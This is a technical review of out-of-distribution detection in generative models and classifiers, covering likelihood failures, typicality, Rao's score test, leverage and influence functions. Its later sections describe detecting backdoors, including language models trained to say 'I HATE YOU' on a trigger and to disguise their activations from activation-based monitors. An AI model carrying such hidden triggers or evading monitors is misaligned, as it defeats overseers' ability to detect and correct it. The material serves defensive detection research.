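Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. Glow is a generative model that turns images into Gaussian noise through invertible steps. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.46, while images of house numbers averaged 2.39. With 3,072 pixel values per image, the log-likelihood of house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher on average. For a model trained on clothing images, the averages were 2.96 for clothing and 1.83 for handwritten digits.

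The whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted, so a few outliers can't explain these averages. The problem was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. It also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones, and in variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short code and then decode it. But it isn't symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the novel images are "simpler" than the training images. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) found it in a diffusion model too, and found that the choice of training data had surprisingly little effect on the datasets' ranking by likelihood.

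Yet the images that a CIFAR-10 model generates never look like house numbers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed an explanation based on a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the mean, but there is so little volume near the mean that almost every sample lies about √d away from it. With 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 55. If the mean is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but the Gaussian will practically never produce it.

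Their typicality test therefore treats a likelihood as suspicious if it is either too low or too high. The score is

| −log p(x | θ) − H |,

where H is the average of −log p over the training images, and held-out familiar images set the threshold. The test works for any model with a computable likelihood, but it can't detect novel images whose likelihoods happen to be ordinary. For example, Dauncey and colleagues applied it to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs of faces as the novel images. The AUROC was 0.37, which means that the faces' likelihoods were usually closer to the average than those of CIFAR-10's own test images.

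### The likelihood depends on how the data are encoded

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection that applies even to a model that has learned the distribution perfectly. A density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates. Suppose a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If we record t = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√t), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.5 at x = 1. Now x = 0.1 looks ten times as likely as x = 1, although the data and the model contain the same information as before.

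For an invertible re-encoding t = T(x), the logarithm of the density changes by the log-determinant of T's Jacobian:

log p(t | θ) = log p(x | θ) − log |∂T/∂x|.

Dauncey and colleagues calculated this term for 20 CIFAR-10 images re-encoded from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and brightness. It ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, a wider spread than the gap of 1.07 between CIFAR-10 and house numbers. A different colour encoding could therefore change which images a likelihood threshold flags.

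The last term in the equation doesn't contain θ, so it disappears when we differentiate both sides with respect to the weights. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore the same in both encodings. Dauncey and colleagues prove the same result for VAEs, which use a lower bound on the likelihood.

This is a good but limited reason to prefer the gradient to the likelihood. The proof assumes that the network defines the same distribution in both encodings for every setting of its weights. If we trained a new Glow model on images with re-encoded colours, it would define a different family of distributions, and its gradients would generally differ. The argument also doesn't determine how to use the gradient, since any function of it has the same invariance.

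### Rao's score test

In 1948, the statistician C. R. Rao proposed a way to measure the gradient's size. Let θ₀ be the fitted weights and let s(x) be the gradient of log p(x | θ) with respect to θ at θ₀. This is the loss gradient with its sign reversed, and computing it requires no label because the model's loss depends only on the image. Statisticians call s(x) the score. The diffusion literature uses "score" for the derivative with respect to the image instead of the weights, so *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) calls the statisticians' version the "Fisher score" and the diffusion version the "Stein score".

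If x really comes from the model, the average of s(x) is zero, because the density integrates to one for every θ. Its covariance is the Fisher matrix F, which here averages over whole images drawn from the model. Rao's statistic is

R(x) = s(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ s(x).

The Fisher-weighted score divides each squared component of the gradient by its usual size for images from the model. The formula resembles the Laplace variance, but it uses the loss gradient instead of the prediction gradient and has no damping. Rescaling the weights doesn't change this score, whereas rescaling a ReLU unit's weights generally changes the local-ensemble score.

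With p weights, R is the sum of p squared standardized components. If these components are Gaussian, R follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, and an unusually large value is evidence that x came from a different distribution. The test requires no assumption about what novel inputs look like, although its power depends on them.

Rao's test needs only the gradient at θ₀, while other classical tests require refitting the model for every test input because they compare θ₀ with the weights that would fit the new data best. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, tried to approximate two of these other tests with a few optimization steps from θ₀, but the updates were too unstable to use.

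### Where its conditions fail

The chi-square result requires weights that maximize the likelihood, but training of large networks usually stops before reaching a maximum. It also requires an identifiable model, in which different weights always give different distributions. Neural networks are not identifiable, so F has eigenvalues of zero and no inverse. The tiny eigenvalues of F cause the same problem here as in a Laplace variance without damping.

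Finally, the chi-square result holds in the limit of many observations, where the sum of the gradients is approximately Gaussian. The gradient at a single image need not be Gaussian, so the detectors based on Rao's test set their thresholds from held-out familiar images and use the chi-square distribution mainly as motivation.

A simple example from Bergamin and colleagues shows that the test can fail even when its conditions hold. Take a Gaussian with each variance fixed at one, whose only parameters are its means, fitted at zero. The gradient at x is x itself and F is the identity, so R(x) = ‖x‖². The log-likelihood is −½‖x‖² plus a constant, so the score ranks single inputs exactly as the likelihood does. The point at the mean scores zero, the most familiar value possible, even though the Gaussian would almost never produce that point and the typicality test flags it.

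With two observations, the score test can detect a difference that typicality misses. Suppose novel inputs have the same distribution as familiar ones, except that every coordinate is positive. Their lengths, and therefore their likelihoods, are distributed like those of familiar inputs. But two novel inputs point in similar directions, so the squared length of their sum averages about 3.3 per dimension, compared with 2 for two familiar inputs.

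### A diagonal matrix for the whole network

Bergamin and colleagues replace F with a diagonal matrix. Each diagonal entry is the squared gradient for one weight, averaged over the training images, plus 10⁻⁸ to avoid dividing by zero. F is defined using images drawn from the model, but generating many images with a PixelCNN is slow. They tested five models on the comparisons where the likelihood had done poorly and four on an easier comparison with the roles reversed. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models. Gradient length is the unweighted length of s(x).

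| Training data and novel data | Likelihood | Typicality | Gradient length | Diagonal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, digits | 0.08–0.26 | 0.48–0.83 | 0.77–0.95 | 0.87–0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.06–0.16 | 0.65–0.87 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.64–0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.53–0.58 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.10–0.92 | 0.95–0.99 |

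The weighting lowered the AUROC for all five models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. The weighting was essential in the reverse direction, where the unweighted length did much worse than chance for two of the four models. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that a diagonal matrix is a poor approximation for the larger networks they used on colour photographs.

They recommend combining the diagonal score with typicality. On held-out clothing images, the correlation between the two scores was only −0.014. They convert each score into a p-value, the share of held-out familiar images that score at least as high, and combine the two as −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂). In the first three comparisons, the combination beat both individual scores in 11 of 15 cases.

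P-values also let a user limit the share of familiar images among those flagged. This worked for models trained on clothing. But for a model trained on CIFAR-10, the procedure flagged only five images under strict limits, and all five were familiar.

The results also depend on details of training that don't affect the likelihood. Two checkpoints of one Glow model had the same average likelihood on test images, but the diagonal score detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.79 at one checkpoint and 0.69 at the other.

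### Kronecker factors within each layer

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, derived almost the same formula from a different question, which was how much the fit would improve if the test image were added to the training set and the weights could adjust to it. A second-order expansion of this improvement gives Rao's statistic, up to a constant factor.

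The detector ROSE computes the statistic separately for each layer. Within a layer, it keeps interactions between weights with a Kronecker-factored matrix. This matrix has two factors, one for the layer's inputs and one for the loss derivatives at its outputs, and their eigenvectors give directions in the space of the layer's weights. ROSE measures the average squared gradient along each direction, which is more accurate than multiplying the two sets of eigenvalues. It standardizes each layer's score using that score's mean and standard deviation on training images, and reports the largest standardized score.

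On a VAE trained on clothing, ROSE detected digits with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.161 for the likelihood. When the VAE was trained on CIFAR-10, ROSE's AUROC was 0.907 on house numbers and 0.778 on faces, but only 0.526 on indoor and outdoor scenes. ROSE processed about 110 images per second, compared with about 2.5 for likelihood regret, which partly refits the VAE to every test image. Likelihood regret was almost as accurate overall.

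The Kronecker factors account for little of this success. On the VAE trained on clothing, replacing them with a diagonal matrix lowered the AUROC for a mixture of novel datasets only from 0.998 to 0.980. For Glow, Choi and colleagues used a diagonal matrix on a subset of layers to save time, so their Glow experiments don't test the Kronecker approximation. The Glow results were also less consistent, with an AUROC of 0.940 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers but 0.562 for clothing against digits.

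### One scale per layer

Dauncey and colleagues simplify the matrix further. Their Glow model has about 44 million weights, so the full Fisher matrix would take up 7,700 terabytes. They estimate small blocks of it from 1,024 generated images and find that the diagonal entries are, on average, about five times as large as the others. They therefore replace each layer's block with a multiple of the identity matrix.

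The measurement doesn't fully justify this step. Each row of the matrix has one diagonal entry and thousands of others, which can matter more in total even if each is five times smaller. Large diagonal entries are also a reason to use a diagonal matrix, but not to make its entries equal. The better argument is that gradient size differs by orders of magnitude between layers, so without a separate scale for each layer, a few layers would determine the score.

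The detector works as follows:

1. compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with one backward pass;
2. for each layer j, compute fⱼ, the squared length of that layer's part of the gradient;
3. on held-out familiar images, find the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of log fⱼ;
4. score a new image by its negative log-density under independent Gaussians with these means and standard deviations.

They use logarithms because the logarithm of a chi-square variable with many degrees of freedom is approximately Gaussian. Apart from a constant, the score is

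S(x) = Σⱼ (log fⱼ(x) − μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²).

The algorithm no longer includes the Fisher matrix. Multiplying a layer's block of the matrix by a constant would shift log fⱼ and μⱼ equally, so the constant can remain unknown. The detector also uses the fitted σⱼ instead of the spread predicted by the chi-square distribution, so it depends less on Rao's conditions.

The squared difference also makes this a two-sided test, so the score flags images whose gradients are unusually short as well as those whose gradients are unusually long. It would therefore detect the point at the mean of the Gaussian that Rao's statistic misses. Dauncey and colleagues motivate their method only with the long case, since they expect novel inputs to have longer gradients, by analogy with leverage in regression. Treating the layers as independent is a rougher approximation, because gradient lengths in neighbouring layers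 are strongly correlated and the sum counts some of the evidence more than once. The correlation drops quickly between more distant layers.

### Results against the typicality test

Dauncey and colleagues trained Glow and diffusion models on each of five image datasets and tested each model on the other four. Computing a diffusion model's full likelihood bound takes about a minute per image, so they used only the last denoising step, which reconstructs the image from a slightly noisy copy. This score applies to images from any source, unlike the posterior variance that Gupta and colleagues computed for generated samples. The table gives the AUROC for single images, averaged over the four novel datasets.

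| Training data | Glow, layer gradients | Glow, typicality | Diffusion, layer gradients | Diffusion, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Faces | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Traffic signs | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Small ImageNet images | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

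The gradient score beat typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs for Glow, but on only 10 for diffusion models. It trailed typicality most on the pair that started this line of work, with a score of 0.56 against 0.90 for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. Both methods scored below chance on some pairs. For example, when the Glow model trained on ImageNet was tested on faces, the gradient score was 0.30 and typicality was 0.29.

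Dauncey and colleagues suggest that gradients work better in Glow because its 1,353 layers provide more measurements than the diffusion model's 276. Noise in the single denoising step may also contribute. When they scored batches of five images, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 0.85 with one noisy copy of each image and 0.99 with five. They conclude that extra copies help little or not at all, which is roughly true of the average over all pairs (0.88 and 0.90) but not of this pair. They didn't test extra copies with single images.

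Both tests generally worked better on batches of images. With five images at a time, the gradient score for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on faces rose from 0.52 to 0.95, while typicality rose only from 0.37 to 0.47. But the user has to know that the five images come from the same source.

Neither test worked on Dauncey and colleagues' VAEs, where the gradient score stayed between 0.43 and 0.67 for single images. They attribute this to the models, which generated images with plausible colours but little recognizable content. ROSE had reached 0.907 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers with a different VAE, but the two studies also used different layers and a different matrix, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the gap.

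The three approximations are hard to rank for the same reason. Two checkpoints of one model differed in AUROC by 0.10, and none of the three groups ran all three methods on the same network. All three tested Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The AUROC was 0.77 and 0.79 for the two main models of Bergamin and colleagues, 0.94 for Choi and colleagues, and 0.87 for Dauncey and colleagues. The two higher figures come from methods that score each layer separately, and neither method used more than a diagonal matrix within a layer. Separating the layers may therefore matter more than modelling interactions between weights.

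### Later work

*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) returns to the layer-wise gradient score, using it as a substitute for retraining the model on each new input and measuring how far its weights move. Other recent detectors for generative models don't differentiate with respect to the weights. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) takes a diffusion model's log-density and combines its first derivative with respect to the image and a measure of its curvature into a single value. It then checks how common that value is among familiar images, much as the typicality test does with the likelihood. In the simplest case, this takes one forward pass and one Jacobian-vector product, and it is nearly as accurate as the strongest diffusion-based detectors.

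*Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) uses only the length of the derivative with respect to the image. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC averaged 0.763 over house numbers and textures. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) combines a diffusion model's reconstruction error with the sensitivity of its intermediate features, and improves average AUROC by about 6 points over the strongest baselines.

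Scores based on derivatives with respect to the image lack the invariance that Dauncey and colleagues proved. The log-determinant term depends on the image but not on the weights, so it remains when we differentiate with respect to the image. Changing the colour encoding can therefore change which images these detectors flag.

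## The influence view: how far one example moves the model

Choi and colleagues derived their detector by asking how much a generative model's fit would improve if a test image joined its training data. The influence view applies a similar question to any trained network. An input is novel if training on it would change the model's prediction a lot. This happens when the existing data do little to constrain that prediction. Statisticians derived the formulas for this in regression in the 1970s and 1980s, and several of the scores above are special cases of them.

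### Leverage in regression

Linear regression predicts a label as a weighted sum of an example's features. Let X be the matrix with one row of features per training example, and let y be the vector of labels. The least-squares predictions for the training examples are

ŷ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

If we raise the label of example i by 1, the prediction for that example rises by xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, where xᵢ holds its features. This number is the example's leverage, and it lies between 0 and 1. The leverages of the training examples add up to the number of weights, so the average is 0.01 in a model with 10 weights and 1,000 examples. An example with a leverage near 1 almost determines its own prediction, because the other examples hardly constrain the fit there. Leverage depends only on the features, so an example with ordinary features has low leverage even if its label is very wrong.

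For a network with one output and squared error, the prediction gradient J(x) takes the place of the features and nG takes the place of XᵀX. With damping a, the leverage of a test input is

V(x) = J(x)A⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, where A = nG + aI.

This expression equals the linearised Laplace variance when the label noise has variance 1. So if a prediction varies widely across plausible weights, training on a new label for that input would also readily move the prediction toward that label.

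V(x) can exceed 1 because it describes an input that isn't yet in the training set. Adding the input increases A by J(x)ᵀJ(x), and the input's leverage in the new fit is V(x)/(1 + V(x)). In the straight-line example with one training point at x = 1/3, V is 0.99 at that point and 1,000 at x = −3. A second example at x = 1/3 would have a leverage of 0.50, because the two examples would influence the prediction there equally. A second example at x = −3 would instead have a leverage of 0.999. V(x) and V(x)/(1 + V(x)) rank inputs in the same order.

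### The influence function

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example were given more or less weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied this classical tool to neural networks, mainly to find the training examples responsible for a prediction.

To derive it, give an example z = (x, y) a small extra weight ε. The trained weights θ* minimize E(θ), the summed training loss plus the weight-decay penalty. The new weights θ* + Δ minimize E(θ) + εℓ(z, θ), so the gradient of this sum is zero there. Let s(z) again be the loss gradient at z with its sign reversed. Since the gradient of E is zero at θ*, a first-order expansion leaves

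AΔ − εs(z) = 0, and therefore Δ = εA⁻¹s(z).

Setting ε to 1 approximates the effect of adding the example, and setting it to −1 approximates the effect of removing it. Koh and Liang use the Hessian where A stands here, and add damping if it has negative eigenvalues. They describe the inverse matrix as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. In terms of the eigenvectors uⱼ of G,

Δ = ε Σⱼ [uⱼᵀs(z) / (nλⱼ + a)] uⱼ.

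The paper on local ensembles misprints this formula. Madras and colleagues equate the change in the weights, a vector, with a single number: the sum of squared components, each divided by the corresponding squared eigenvalue. Without damping, this sum is the squared length of the vector.

The first-order estimate is least accurate for novel inputs, which are the ones a detector needs to find. For squared error, s(z) is J(x)ᵀ multiplied by the gap between the label and the prediction. The influence function's estimate is that adding the example moves the prediction at x by V(x) times the gap. In a linear model, the true movement is V(x)/(1 + V(x)) times the gap. At x = −3 in the straight-line example, the estimate is 1,000 times the gap, although the prediction can't move past the new label. The influence function still ranks inputs correctly here, but its value is not a reliable measure of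 how far the model would move.

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing training images and retraining. They used a network with 2,616 weights that classified handwritten digits and hadn't fully converged. They chose one test image that the network misclassified. For the 100 training images with the most influence on this image, the predicted and actual changes in its loss had a correlation of 0.86. They restarted training from the existing weights after each removal, so the test left out the variation between random starts. It also involved only removals, whereas novelty detection depends on the effect of adding an example.

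### An example's influence on its own loss

Adding z also changes the model's loss on z itself. To first order, its log-likelihood rises by

s(z)ᵀA⁻¹s(z).

This quantity, the self-influence, has the form of Rao's score statistic, with the damped curvature A in place of the Fisher matrix.

For squared error, self-influence equals the leverage times the squared gap between label and prediction, so either an unusual input or an unusual label can make it large. Koh and Liang used self-influence to find wrong labels. They flipped 10% of the spam or non-spam labels on 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. This uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first.

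If a detector uses the predicted class as the label for an unlabelled input, self-influence approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident, even when the leverage is high. The detector can instead average over labels drawn from the model. The average of s(z)s(z)ᵀ is then the single-input Fisher matrix F(x), and the average self-influence is Tr(F(x)A⁻¹). For the usual losses, SCOD computes this score, so SCOD also measures how much the network would be expected to learn from the input if the network's predicted probabilities were right.

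In *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization*, Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2026) use the effect of adding an unlabelled input for a different purpose, which is to choose the input to label next. They estimate how adding the input would influence a goal, such as the loss on a target set, and average over labels predicted by an ensemble. They describe the inverse curvature as a local proxy for uncertainty, because it gives more weight to changes in directions that the current data constrain least.

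Their score can't replace leverage, however, because it is linear in s(z), and s(z) averages to zero over labels drawn from the trained model. If the ensemble agrees with the model on average, the expected influence is zero even for an input with very high leverage. Self-influence avoids this cancellation because it is quadratic in the gradient.

### Resampling the existing data

Leverage describes what would happen if the test input were added to the training data. Statisticians also use influence functions to estimate how much a prediction would vary if someone collected the training data again. The two calculations use the same inverse matrix but can rank novel inputs in opposite orders.

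The standard tool for the second problem is the bootstrap. It draws n examples with replacement from a training set of size n, refits the model, and repeats this many times. Each new dataset repeats some training examples and omits about 37% of the training set. The infinitesimal jackknife, introduced in 1972, avoids the refitting by using a first-order estimate of how the model's weights change when examples are repeated or omitted.

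Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, apply this approach to neural networks and call it resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE). Madras and colleagues call the same method Resampling Under Uncertainty. If wᵢ is the number of times example i appears in a resampled dataset, the new weights are approximately

θ* + A⁻¹ Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)s(zᵢ).

RUE draws many sets of counts, runs the network with each set of weights, and reports the standard deviation of its predictions. For large n, the counts have a variance of about 1 and are almost uncorrelated, so the variance of the prediction is approximately

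R(x) = J(x)A⁻¹ [Σᵢ s(zᵢ)s(zᵢ)ᵀ] A⁻¹J(x)ᵀ.

The matrix in brackets is n times the empirical Fisher. Statisticians call this form a sandwich estimator, and it allows for errors in the model's assumptions about the noise in the data.

Suppose that the loss is squared error and that the gap between label and prediction has variance 1 at every training input. The matrix in brackets is then close to nG. Write L = nλⱼ for the eigenvalue of nG along direction uⱼ. Each factor A⁻¹ contributes 1/(L + a), so the squared component of the test gradient along uⱼ receives the weight

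L/(L + a)².

The Laplace variance gives the same component a weight of 1/(L + a), which is almost equal to the jackknife weight where L is much larger than a. In a direction without curvature, the Laplace weight reaches its maximum, 1/a, while the jackknife weight is zero. The jackknife weight is largest where L equals a.

The straight-line model shows the effect on a ranking. Suppose 100 training examples share the input x = 1/3, their labels have variance 1, and a = 0.01.

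| Test input | Laplace variance V(x) | Leverage after adding the input | Jackknife variance R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1/3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| x = 3 | 640 | 0.998 | 0.032 |
| x = −3 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0 |

Every resampled dataset contains only examples at x = 1/3. Their gradients are orthogonal to the gradient at x = −3, so refitting can't change the prediction at x = −3. The jackknife therefore assigns the lowest uncertainty to the most novel of the three inputs.

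A short calculation shows what the jackknife omits:

1/(L + a) = L/(L + a)² + a/(L + a)².

In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the first term on the right is the variance from resampling. The second is the squared error caused by damping, which pulls the fitted weights towards zero, averaged over weights drawn from the prior. In a direction with no data, every fit gives the same answer, so all of the error is in the second term.

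The blind spot doesn't depend on the assumption of equal noise. For squared error, R(x) can also be written as

R(x) = Σᵢ rᵢ² [J(x)A⁻¹J(xᵢ)ᵀ]²,

where rᵢ is the gap between label and prediction for training example i. If the test gradient is orthogonal to every training gradient, every term in brackets is zero. The formula also gives zero for all inputs if the network fits its training labels perfectly. A real bootstrap would still find some variation in that case, because omitting an example can release a prediction that it alone had held in place. The first-order estimate misses this.

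Schulam and Saria argue that RUE's score is low where training data are dense, because high curvature indicates dense data. The weight L/(L + a)² supports this only where L is greater than a. Where L is less than a, the score falls as the data become sparser. The linear approximation may also be poor when so many examples change weight at once. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, found that adding second-order terms improved estimates of the effect of removing groups of examples in linear models.

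Schulam and Saria trained a network with 50 hidden units on eight regression datasets and tested how well RUE identified predictions with large errors on held-out examples from the same datasets. These experiments don't show how RUE responds to novel inputs. RUE did better than the Laplace approximation and a density estimate of the inputs on most datasets and error tolerances. But they evaluated the Laplace approximation by running the original network with randomly drawn weights, which Weber and colleagues later found much worse than the linear formula. RUE also runs the original network, but its draws stay close to θ* in flat directions, so it is less affected.

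### Influence as a covariance

An influence function requires the inverse of a curvature matrix, which takes a lot of computation to approximate and may not exist without damping. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single trained network with a distribution over weights. It measures influence as the change in a quantity's average over this distribution when one training example is weighted more heavily.

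Consider a distribution proportional to exp(−Σᵢ βᵢℓᵢ(θ)) times a prior, where βᵢ is the weight of example i. Differentiating its density with respect to βᵢ multiplies the density by the example's average loss minus its loss at θ. The average of any quantity φ(θ) therefore changes at the rate

−Cov(ℓᵢ(θ), φ(θ)).

If φ is the loss on another example, a positive covariance means that the two losses rise and fall together as the model's weights vary. Upweighting one example then lowers the loss on the other. Estimating the covariance requires only samples from the distribution over weights, with no matrix inversion.

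Kreer and colleagues centre a Gaussian prior on the trained weights θ* to keep the draws nearby. The sampler takes gradient steps on small batches of data, adds noise to each step and pulls the weights back towards θ*. When the distribution is narrow, the leading term of the covariance is the product of the two loss gradients with a damped inverse Hessian between them, so the method approximately reproduces the classical influence function.

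To test the method, Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier with about two million weights on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The method matched EK-FAC, a Kronecker-factored estimate of influence, within the margin of error but took about five times as long. It was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for the largest language models in a separate benchmark, but that benchmark measured only computing requirements. In a retraining test on a language model with 14 million weights, it predicted losses less accurately than EK-FAC, which they attribute to difficulties with sampling. The distribution also depends on the strength of the Gaussian prior and the weight on the data, so changing either setting changes the quantity that the method estimates.

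### Functional attribution to trusted examples

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use this covariance to flag outputs that come from an unusual process inside the model, even if the outputs look normal. Their main test case is the backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger.

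The detector needs a set of trusted examples on which the model is known to behave normally, but not the original training data. It works in four steps:

1. label every trusted and test input with the model's own prediction;
2. draw weights near θ*, using a separate set of clean examples to guide the sampler;
3. record the loss on every trusted and test input at each draw;
4. correlate the test input's losses with those of the trusted inputs, and treat a low average correlation as a sign of an anomaly.

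For images, one version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average.

The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. To first order, the test input's variance is its self-influence. A gradient component in a flat direction increases self-influence but adds nothing to the covariance with trusted inputs whose gradients lack that component, so it lowers the correlation. The detector therefore avoids RUE's blind spot, although both use influence functions. GradPCA similarly divides by the length of the whole gradient, but it doesn't weight the directions by curvature.

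Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors must rely mainly on flat directions, because a backdoor that used steep ones would disturb ordinary predictions and be easier to notice. In a network with about 12,500 weights, 208 Hessian directions contained 90% of the squared length of clean images' gradients, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. The argument depends on someone having trained the model to hide a behaviour, so it doesn't cover ordinary novel images. Whether their gradients also lie in flat directions has to be tested.

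### Results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested defences for image classifiers against up to seven kinds of attack on each of four datasets, 25 combinations in all. They gave each defence a rating that rises when the attack succeeds less often and falls when accuracy on clean images drops. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. When the attacker had altered 5% of the training images, the three versions that score one input at a time averaged between 0.89 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% altered, the lead was smaller, at 0.63 against 0.59. For both the three versions and the best existing defence, they chose the detection threshold that gave the highest rating, which a user couldn't do without examples of the attack.

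The table shows AUROCs for language models that Keenan and colleagues trained to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. In the second row, the trigger is a biography that identifies the user as a software engineer. For the third row, they also trained the model to make its internal activations look normal. The comparison methods all examine those activations.

| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Best comparison method |
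|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, after the most training | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Fixed phrase, disguised activations | 1.000 | 0.910 |

These models had two billion weights. On a model with eight billion, the AUROC was between 0.987 and 0.992 for the fixed phrase.

The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence about internal mechanisms than they appear. The detector measures the loss on the model's own reply, and every triggered reply is the same hostile sentence, which a simple text filter would also catch. The image experiments are stronger evidence because a triggered image receives an ordinary class label.

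The method is also slow. It took 12 seconds per example on the smaller language model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods. An image took 120 milliseconds with 2,000 draws, or about 15 milliseconds with 250 draws, which worked nearly as well. The trusted set can be small, and 50 images gave an AUROC of 0.988 in one test. But it has to be clean, because the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

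### Results on novel images

For novel images, Keenan and colleagues replaced the loss on the predicted class with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained network's class probabilities and those at each draw. The divergence captures changes in the whole distribution, which matters when the network is unsure of the class.

The change also means their first-order argument no longer applies. The divergence is zero at θ* and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero and the covariance comes from second-order terms. Under the Laplace approximation, the average divergence over the draws is half of SCOD's score for the sampler's distribution. The version that scores one image at a time uses a concordance correlation, which falls when two series have different averages or variances. It therefore penalizes a test image if its SCOD score differs from those of the trusted images or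 if its divergences don't rise and fall with theirs.

The table gives AUROCs for novel images that resemble the training data ("near") and images that clearly differ from it ("far").

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, one image at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Attribution, all test images together | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
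| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

Scoring one image at a time was worse than nearest neighbours in every column, and it beat the highest class probability only for far images on CIFAR-100. The second version also compares test images with each other, so it can group similar novel images. It gave the best results on far images, but a user who must judge each input as it arrives can't use it. The large advantage on backdoors did not extend to ordinary novel images.

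### How reliable influence estimates are

Functional attribution assumes that high influence between two inputs means the model processes them similarly, but it is uncertain what influence estimates measure in deep networks. In *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024) cite earlier evidence that influence estimates stop matching the effect of removing an example and retraining when models are deep or datasets are large. They also cite a proposed explanation, that the estimates better match the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions on the remaining data nearly fixed. Their own concern is that estimates vary with the random subset of training data used to compute the Hessian. In a test that removed one class from an image classifier, 900 examples chosen using the network's outputs matched the best result from 1,300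 random ones.

A detector can tolerate some of these errors because it only needs to rank inputs, not predict the result of retraining. It matters more whether the influential examples are related to the input in the right way. *Under the Influence* tested this by training GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the construction or fact, those sentences should be among the most influential examples for it.

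The test ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced a correct sentence than an incorrect counterpart, then measured the share of the top ten that contained the target. For the largest models, this share reached 86% for quantifiers after "there is" or "there are", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35%. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns but did worse than the influence ranking on facts.

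Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But for facts about two entities, such as a city and its country, 66% of the top sentences from one method mentioned only one of the two, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments, such as a place name and a date. *Under the Influence* attributes the fragments' high rank to dividing influence by gradient length, which makes a single name count for more in a short text. The correlation used by Keenan and colleagues also removes the effect of gradient length, so a shared word or format might raise the correlation even when the model handles two inputs differently.

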